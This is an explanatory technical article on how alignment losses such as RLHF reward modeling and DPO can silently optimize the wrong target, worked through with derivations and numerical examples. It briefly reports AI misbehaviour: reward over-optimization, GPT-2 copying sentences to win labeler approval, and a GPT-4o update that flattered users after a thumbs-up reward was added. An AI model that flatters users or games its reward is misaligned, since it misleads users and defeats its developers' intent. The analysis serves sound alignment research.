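# Hidden flaws in alignment training losses, and how to find them by analysis

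## What an alignment loss is meant to do, and how it can fail unseen

An alignment loss is a function that a training program minimizes to bring a language model's behavior closer to what people want. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces fluency and knowledge, but it does not make helpful text more likely than harmful or foolish text. Alignment training comes afterwards, and much of it relies on human judgments that one response is better than another. The loss turns those judgments into a number, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Whether this produces the model the developers intended depends on whether the formula expresses their intention. Researchers have shown by calculation that several widely used losses fail to do this, even though training had seemed to work because the loss fell and the model's answers improved.

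### From comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has kept much the same form since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had GPT-2 write four continuations of a passage and asked paid labelers to pick the best. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices by giving each response a single score. They then trained GPT-2 with a reinforcement learning algorithm that made continuations with high scores more probable. After training with 5,000 comparisons per task, labelers preferred the new model's text to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time. Later work usually starts from a model that has already learned from human demonstrations, and asks labelers to choose between two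 responses instead of four.

The model being trained is called the policy, $\pi$, and it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

Getting scores out of comparisons takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

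$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score, or reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. The assumption is a strong one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can run in cycles, with people preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

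A high score is not enough by itself. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on a sentiment score with nothing to hold it back, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

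This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL)-regularized objective, averaged over prompts in practice. It uses the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, which keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is still accurate and preserves some variety in the responses.

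### The optimum, on two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives $a$ with probability 0.2 and $b$ with probability 0.8, the rewards are $r(a)=1$ and $r(b)=0$, and $\beta=0.5$. If the trained policy gives $a$ with probability $p$, the objective is

$$J(p) = p - 0.5\left[p\log\frac{p}{0.2} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.8}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

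$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\,e^{1/0.5} = 0.25\times 7.39 = 1.85,$$

so $p = 0.649$. The optimum takes the reference policy's odds and multiplies them by the exponential of the reward gap over $\beta$.

At that point $J = 0.412$. The unchanged reference policy gives $J = 0.2$. Always answering $a$ gets the full reward of 1, but its KL of $\log 5 = 1.61$ brings a penalty of 0.805, so $J = 0.195$, slightly worse than no training. The intended policy therefore still gives the inferior response 35% of the time, which someone reading its samples might well mistake for a defect.

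The same pattern holds for any number of responses:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the optimum, substitute $r(x,y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \beta\log Z(x)$ into the objective. The reference terms cancel and leave

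$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. The maximum value is $\beta\log Z$, which in the example is $0.5\log 2.28 = 0.412$, as before. Every other policy falls below this maximum by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

### From the optimum to DPO

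Reinforcement learning on this objective takes a lot of compute, because the policy must keep generating text while it trains. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither the reward model nor the generation. DPO follows from the formula for $\pi^*$ in four steps.

1. Start from the optimum, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$.

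2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)\big), \qquad h^*(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

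4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. This turns $h^*$ into $h_\theta$. Then choose the parameters that make the recorded comparisons most probable, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity $h_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. At the optimum of the two-response example, it is $0.5\log(0.649/0.2) = 0.588$ for $a$ and $0.5\log(0.351/0.8) = -0.412$ for $b$. The gap equals the true reward gap of 1, and $\sigma(1)$ recovers the 73%.

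DPO made preference training possible for groups that could not get RLHF to run. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert dates its wide adoption to the autumn of 2023, a few months after the paper. DPO's derivation is correct, but its formula linking reward and policy describes the optimal policy, and the last step applies that formula to a policy that may be far from the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution.

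Reinforcement learning has remained common for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response according to the result. The average replaces a value model, a second large network that the older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains to predict rewards. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy, and it adds an estimate of the KL penalty directly to the loss, whereas PPO subtracted the penalty from the reward. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many later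 reasoning systems drop the penalty.

### Where intention and result can part

Between what developers want and what the trained model does lie four links, and a fault in any one of them is enough.

The written objective can differ from the intended one. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between a true objective and the proxy used for learning. Its example is a self-driving car that should drive "safely and comfortably", a goal nobody knows how to write in full as a loss. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this gap when they trained GPT-2 to summarize. Their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons,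 respectively, but the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post by the same team, explains that labelers could work fast by choosing whichever summary copied. No calculation on the loss would have exposed this problem, because training produced the behavior that the labels rewarded.

A loss's population minimizer, the solution that training would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimization, can differ from the developer's objective. Suppose a developer wants a model to predict the average rating of a response, and two thirds of raters give it 1 while one third give it 10. The average is 4, but a model trained to minimize absolute error will learn to predict 1, because the median minimizes absolute error. More data won't correct this. The loss curve falls and flattens as usual, so finding the mistake takes a line of algebra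 or a check against the actual average.

The population minimizer can also differ from the solution that training reaches on finite data or with a limited model. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time and the dataset holds four comparisons between them, there is about a 28% chance that $a$ wins all four. Hard labels record only which response won, so those four records would look the same if nobody ever preferred $b$. A network too small or too constrained to represent the right scores will miss the population minimizer however many comparisons it is trained on. Reward models must also score text unlike anything in the comparisons, because the policy produces such text during reinforcement learning. Raheja and Pochhi list this difficulty among the basic approximations of RLHF.

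The last link runs from the objective's gradient to the expected update. Reinforcement learning cannot compute the gradient of expected reward exactly, because that would require a sum over all possible responses. It uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

whose right-hand side an algorithm can estimate by drawing a few responses. Each step is noisy. What counts is the expected update, the average step over all the samples the algorithm might draw.

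In the two-response example, with $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and $p=0.2$, drawing $a$ gives a step of $1\times(1-p)=0.8$ and drawing $b$ gives zero. The average is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, which equals the true gradient, $p(1-p)$. Subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 from both rewards changes the steps to 0.4 and 0.1, but the average is still $0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.1=0.16$. Lambert gives the general rule that a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, provided it does not depend on the sampled response. Other changes to the multiplier are not guaranteed to preserve the expected update. Individual steps vary widely in either case, so a developer watching them cannot tell by eye whether their mean has changed.

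### Why samples seldom show the gap

A silent failure occurs when a loss optimizes something other than what its designers intended, and loss curves and sampled outputs do not reveal the difference. Most such flaws leave the training signal partly right, so the model still improves. Seeing that it should have improved differently would require comparing it with the intended optimum, which nobody has.

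A fault in the KL term could drive the policy in the two-response example to $p=0.9$ instead of 0.649. This policy scores 0.327 on the intended objective, above the reference policy's 0.2, so training has still helped. If judges compare each policy's responses with the reference policy's, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities and splitting ties evenly, the faulty policy wins 66% of comparisons and the correct optimum wins 60%. Win rate increases with response quality but includes no penalty for divergence, so the usual evaluation would rank the faulty policy higher.

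Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged this limit. In one experiment they used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could plot the reward each method achieved against its KL from the reference policy. Both methods have the same objective, but PPO achieved less reward than DPO at every level of KL, even when it had access to the true reward. On summarization and dialogue they did not know the true reward, so they used win rates judged by GPT-4. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Those figures rank the two methods but do not measure how far either one is from $\pi^*$.

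Even with a known reward, the optimum is hard to compute. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After two million training episodes, their policy's reward was still significantly below this estimate, and longer training largely closed the gap. For larger divergences from the original model, the estimate would have needed more samples than they could practically draw.

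The checks are weaker still outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, the developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards. Benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new model. Some expert testers thought that it "felt off", but no test measured flattery. The fault was in the choice of reward, not the mathematics of the loss, but the developers would have had to rely on the same evaluations to catch a mathematical fault.

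In a contrasting case, Ziegler and colleagues reported in their 2019 paper that a rewrite of the code had reversed the sign of the reward. They remark that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because reversing the whole expression $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for leaving the reference policy. But the bug flipped the penalty's sign too, so it remained a penalty, and training minimized the reward while keeping the policy close to natural language. In effect, the optimum was proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(-r/\beta)$. With the numbers used above, the probability of the better response falls from 20% to 3%.

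Labelers had instructions to mark sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep while it trained and found out when the run had finished. OpenAI suggested that a stop cord of the kind Toyota gives its assembly workers would have let any labeler halt the process. A single page of output was enough to show that something had gone badly wrong, and in which direction. Had the bug merely halved $\beta$, the text would have read normally. (The paper itself prints the reward model's loss without its minus sign. Taken literally, that formula would train the model to contradict the labelers. The code evidently had it right.)

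Some silent failures first appeared as unexplained measurements. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop in DPO's win rate late in training and asked whether it was over-optimization, the decline in real quality that occurs when a policy is optimized too far against an imperfect reward. They left the question open. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimization before the end of the first pass through the data and concludes that it is intrinsic to learning from preferences, not specific to the RLHF pipeline. That may be so, but a fault in any of the four links could produce a falling curve, and identifying which one is responsible requires a derivation.

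Other flaws were first found through algebra. The formula for the DPO loss is enough to show that if one response wins every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. It takes experiments to measure how much this matters in a real run, where training stops early and one network handles thousands of prompts at once.

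## Finding what a reward model converges to

Reward modeling is the first step in the pipeline, and a developer can work out what its loss converges to without training anything. Give every response its own score, free to take any value, and set the derivative of the loss to zero. For each response $i$ this gives

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=w_i,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that $i$ won. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, put the condition in terms of sport: each team's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. With few comparisons, these equations may have no finite solution. With unlimited comparisons from people who disagree, they usually have one, but it can rank the responses in an order that the developers did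 not intend.

### One comparison, infinite gap

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces reward modeling to one prompt with three possible responses, called arms as in bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among a few fixed options. The true rewards of the three arms are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

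Arm 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons with arm 2, and the fitted gap is $\log(731/269)=1.00$, which is correct. For arm 3 the equation is $\sigma(r_3-r_1)=1$ if it won and $\sigma(r_3-r_1)=0$ if it lost, and no finite gap satisfies either. If arm 1 won, the loss on that record is 0.69 at a gap $r_1-r_3$ of 0, 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The fitted gap is therefore infinite whichever arm won. It has the right sign if arm 1 won, which has probability 0.73, but with probability 0.27 arm 3 won and the fit places a worthless response infinitely far above the best one.

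The infinite gap is harmful even when its sign is right. On new comparisons of arms 1 and 3, the true gap of 1 gives an expected loss of 0.58, while a gap of 10 gives 2.69 if the sign is right and 7.31 if it is wrong.

Their Theorem 2.2 generalizes the example. For any dataset size $n$ above 500, there is a three-arm problem with these rewards in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison is between arms 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$. The chance that they are compared exactly once is then $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is above 0.36, and arm 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Both events therefore occur with probability above 0.09.

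This is consistent with the classical result, which Zhu and colleagues also state, that the fitted scores converge to the true rewards as data accumulate. The classical result assumes fixed sampling probabilities, so every pair is eventually compared many times, whereas in the theorem the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. Preference datasets for language models are closer to the theorem's setting, because new comparisons mostly involve new prompts and responses.

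A developer could easily miss the problem in the three-arm case. A test set drawn the same way would contain the rare pair about once in a thousand records, so a wrong gap of 10 would raise the average test loss by less than 0.007. The rise becomes visible only when a large share of the pairs are rare.

The error harms the policy far more than it raises the average loss. Suppose training stops when arm 3's fitted score is 3 above arm 1's, so the scores for the three arms are 1, 0 and 4. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, the formula for the optimal policy gives arm 1 a probability of 0.2%. The true rewards would have given it 79%, and the untrained reference gives it 33%. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for a policy with no KL penalty: with probability at least 0.09, it chooses an arm with reward 0 when an arm with reward 1 is available. A KL penalty would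 not prevent this if the reward model trained to convergence, because the KL from a uniform policy over three arms can't exceed $\log 3=1.10$ and the error in the reward has no limit. Heavy-tailed reward errors, which are related but less extreme, also defeat KL penalties.

### What the derivation added

Zhu and colleagues credit Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI with reporting in 2022 that a reward model could generally train for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, before its test loss could start to rise. The problem of infinite scores was known much earlier. Butler and Whelan cite a theorem that Ford published in 1957: finite scores exist exactly when there is no way to split the teams into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. Arm 3 against arms 1 and 2 is such a split. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes that in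 this case, gradient descent without regularization drives the scores to infinity.

Zhu and colleagues added an explanation of why the test loss rises after one epoch. The rise alone could also be due to a bad learning rate, a network that is too large or a poor choice of test set. In their derivation, the cause is the combination of hard labels and rarely compared pairs, which would remain even with a perfect optimizer. The derivation also predicts that the damage will fall on those pairs.

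It also explains why one epoch works as well as it does. In the bandit setting, they show that a single gradient step from equal scores gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. If arm 3 wins its one comparison, the net wins are 461 for arm 1, 1 for arm 3 and −462 for arm 2, so the best arm is still on top. An arm that annotators rarely see can't get far from zero. But very early stopping replaces one error with another, because net wins depend on how often a response is compared as well as how often it wins. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons nets 200 and beats one that wins 90 of 100, which nets 80.

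### Iterative Data Smoothing

Their remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS), changes the labels during training. Every record starts with a hard label of $y=1$ for the winner. Each epoch then has two steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the scores, with learning rate $\alpha$, using the current labels.
2. Move each label a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the model's own prediction: $y \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,y+\eta\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the recorded winner and loser.

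When a record's label $y$ is below 1, its loss is lowest at a finite gap, where $\sigma(r_w-r_l)=y$, instead of at an infinite one. The step sizes are chosen so that the method treats frequent and rare pairs differently. Frequent pairs produce large gradients on the scores, which reach the observed win rate before the labels have moved much. For a rare pair, the label drops toward one half while the scores have barely changed, and the gradient vanishes.

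In the three-arm example, suppose the scores start at zero, the steps are small, $\alpha/\eta=100$, and arm 3 won its one comparison. The two updates then converge to scores of about 0.46, −0.52 and 0.06 for arms 1, 2 and 3. The gap between arms 1 and 2 is 0.97, close to the correct 1. Arm 1 is ahead of arm 3 by only 0.40, but the policy's chance of choosing arm 1 rises from 0.2% to 63%.

IDS needs the same scrutiny as the loss it replaces. Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix that, with unlimited data, every resting point of IDS gives all arms the same score, so the method would depend on stopping before it reaches one. Their proof seems to describe a slightly different procedure, which assigns label $y$ to the records where $a$ won and $1-y$ to those where $a'$ won, then moves these labels toward opposite predictions. In the printed algorithm, each label moves toward the prediction for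 its own record, and any set of scores is a resting point once the labels match it. In both versions, IDS does not minimize a fixed loss, and its result depends on the step sizes and the starting point. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant whose resting points include the true rewards, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary experiments.

IDS did better in the main experiments. In the bandit setting, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, the ordinary fit's test loss rose with further training, while IDS's kept falling. A competing method that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from rarely compared arms also overfitted. These plots come from a single random seed.

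For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues relabeled prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under IDS continued to fall. For each method, they picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and optimized a small policy against it with PPO. The true reward began to decline within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with IDS. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the ordinary model's test accuracy did not drop much, yet the policies differed significantly in true reward.

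The simulated annotators in these tests followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which human annotators do not. The networks also used $\eta=0.7$, a much faster label update than the theory for frequent pairs allows. Zhu and colleagues found that restoring the best checkpoint after each epoch helped, because a bad set of labels could hurt the model.

### Early stopping and shared features

One objection is that nobody trains a reward model to convergence, and it is a strong one in the three-arm example. Plain gradient descent from equal scores, with a learning rate of 0.1, brings the gap between arms 1 and 2 close to 1 in about 100 steps. If arm 3 won its comparison, it overtakes arm 1 only after about 6,000 steps and leads by 3 after about 150,000. Any sensible stopping rule would end training long before that.

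Large networks fit single records much faster. Cohere, an AI company, reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorized so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. It therefore ran the first stage of training for a single epoch, on about 4 million comparisons relabeled by an ensemble of reward models, and used soft labels throughout. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained reward models for three epochs to study memorization. Validation accuracy was best after the first epoch, at 65% on one dataset and 72% on the other, and longer runs gave substantially worse validation scores. On one of the datasets, the training loss dropped sharply at the end of each epoch, as it would if the model had memorized records from earlier in training.

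Early stopping is now standard practice, but the problem it treats remains, and even a well-chosen stopping point is not always enough. In the PPO experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the policy over-optimized the ordinary reward model even though that model was the best checkpoint from its run.

A better argument for the usual loss is that a network does not give each response its own score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that typical datasets have too few comparisons for that. A typical dataset has $N$ responses and $N/2$ comparisons, so each response is compared with one other response once, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. By Ford's condition, separate scores would make every gap in such a dataset infinite. A reward model is useful only because it computes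 scores from features that responses share, so wins for similar responses can offset a lost comparison for one of them.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward network's predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones, and its reward differences converge to the true differences over most of the embedding space. They assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers, that the true reward is a smooth function of this vector, and that preference probabilities are seldom close to 0 or 1. The network must also have bounded weights, few of them nonzero, and come near the lowest achievable training loss.

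Two features of the theorem limit its usefulness for understanding overfitting. First, its error measure caps the penalty for any one prediction, because the uncapped error, which is the one in Zhu and colleagues' example, can be infinite. Second, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $s$ grows with the smoothness of the reward and with how rarely the probabilities approach 0 or 1. With $s=4$ and an embedding of $d=2{,}048$ numbers, halving the bound would take $2^{513}$ times as much data. Real rewards may depend on only a few directions in the embedding, which would make learning far quicker, but the theorem does not assume this.

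Sharing features does not stop the scores from growing without bound if there are enough features. A linear score on $d$ features can get any $d$ comparisons right, provided that the feature differences are linearly independent, and multiplying all its weights by ten then lowers the loss further. A network with billions of trainable parameters has much more freedom. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the loss. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's training objective and proves that the loss on each comparison then has a single minimizer, at a finite confidence. The proof treats the model's outputs as free variables, as the three-arm analysis does.

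How much the infinity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same best response. This holds if the developer samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It fails for the KL-regularized objective, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Under that objective, an inflated gap with the right sign still gives the wrong policy, which loses the reference policy's variety for no real gain.

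### Unlimited comparisons from people who disagree

More data would fix all the problems described so far, but it doesn't help when annotators want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, most obviously the annotator's identity. They prove that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

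The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons and draw every pair equally often. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. The win equations become

$$F\big(r(a)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b),\qquad F(t)=\sum_b\sigma\big(t-r(b)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$, up to a constant factor. The function $F$ is increasing and is the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists, and the argument still holds with this penalty.

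For example, suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. Solving the win equations gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model puts B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

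If annotators compare A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, but their opinions stay the same, the win equations give 0 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.55 for C, so A now ranks first.

| Choice | Share of annotators | Fit with equal pair counts | Fit with A and B compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 82% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

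Three scores cannot reproduce these three percentages, so the fit gives up accuracy on some pairs to gain it on others. With equal counts, B's unanimous win over C raises B's score above A's, even though A beats B in the data. A scores higher than B only if the two are compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The ranking of the two good responses therefore depends on how often they are compared with C, which nobody would want the model to produce.

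Nothing in the training run would reveal this, since all the scores are finite and the loss settles at its minimum. With equal counts, the fitted ranking agrees with 67% of annotators' choices, while the best possible ranking (A, B, C) agrees with 73%. A developer who sees 67% on a preference dataset has no reason for alarm, because nobody knows the highest agreement a ranking could reach on it.

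*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the general rule that the relevant win rate is the average against responses drawn from the same distribution as the compared responses. The pair counts in the second case would arise if a model produced A and B ten times as often as C. The paper proves that DPO's implicit reward follows the same ordering, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

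### Whether B is the wrong answer

Which of the two fits is correct depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A, so B is better. Now suppose instead that the 60% value B at only 0.1, and the 40% value B at 0.2 and C at 0.1, with the other values unchanged. The averages become 0.14 for B and 0.6 for A, so A is better. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations produce identical comparisons, so no algorithm given only comparisons can pick the better response for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general theorem to this effect.

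Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted ranking matches average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses, have the same distribution for every response, and that distribution is reasonably well behaved. Ordinary noise in judgments may well meet these conditions, but disagreement about values usually doesn't, because it is concentrated on particular responses. They give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college, where most users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer students. Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, so the strength of the minority's need is largely lost. They also acknowledge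 the opposite risk, that a method which responds to the intensity of preferences may serve whoever holds the most extreme views.

Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the 60% who prefer A falsely report the order A, C, B, the average win rate of B falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins with 60%. Annotators who understood the training procedure could exploit this.

This flaw was found through a derivation before the experiments were run. In a synthetic test, responses were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, all annotators valued a response at its own number. Above 0.8, half valued it at twice its number and the rest valued it at zero. Average utility therefore rose steadily from 0 to 1, but the average win rate fell from about 0.9 to 0.45 where disagreement began. The scores of an ordinary reward model closely followed the win rate.

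The second experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the standard that applied to each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for one trained on both. The 25.1% rate is consistent with Borda count, though a plain average of the two standards might produce a similar figure.

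Distributional preference learning, the proposed repair, has the reward model output a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is wide where hidden context matters. On the combined data, the features of the responses explained 53% of the variance in scores, against 89% and 77% on the separate halves, so the method detected the mixture without being given information about it. Judging responses by a score near the bottom of their distribution lowered the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the better of two versions. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from this cautious rule, since without it both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

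### How much average utility the fit can lose

A wrong ranking may lower users' utility slightly or severely. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 means the learned policy always does as well as the best permitted one, while a distortion of 5 means users may get as little as a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

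They assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. The constant $\kappa$, which they write as $\beta$, is the same for everyone and sets how reliably people choose what they value more. Each user is a fresh draw from the population, the number of users is unlimited, and the policy can take any form within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out how a network generalizes.

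Noisy choices are useful in this setting, because how often people choose $x$ carries some information about how much they prefer it. The information is imperfect because $\sigma$ is curved. Near zero its slope is $1/4$, but the straight line from its value at 0 to its value at $\kappa$ has the smaller slope $(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12)/\kappa$. A strong preference moves the win rate by less, per unit of utility, than a weak one. The ratio of the two slopes is

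$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

and when each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this. If people choose their least preferred response over their most preferred one 1% of the time, then $\kappa=\log 99\approx4.6$ and $D=2.34$.

The proof constructs a population in which every pair of responses splits users exactly 50–50. At $\kappa=4.6$, 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences cancel the many weak ones in the comparisons, but the special response has an average utility of 0.023, 2.34 times the others' average of about 0.0098. With many responses to choose from, a method given only 50–50 splits has almost no chance of finding the special one. If each user provides several comparisons,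 a method might exploit the connections between that user's answers, but the bound still holds for methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other.

Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL constraint, it chooses the Borda winner. For large $\kappa$, its distortion is then at least about $\kappa$, which is about twice the minimum. The distortion never exceeds $D^2$, which is 5.5 in the example. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so the same bounds apply.

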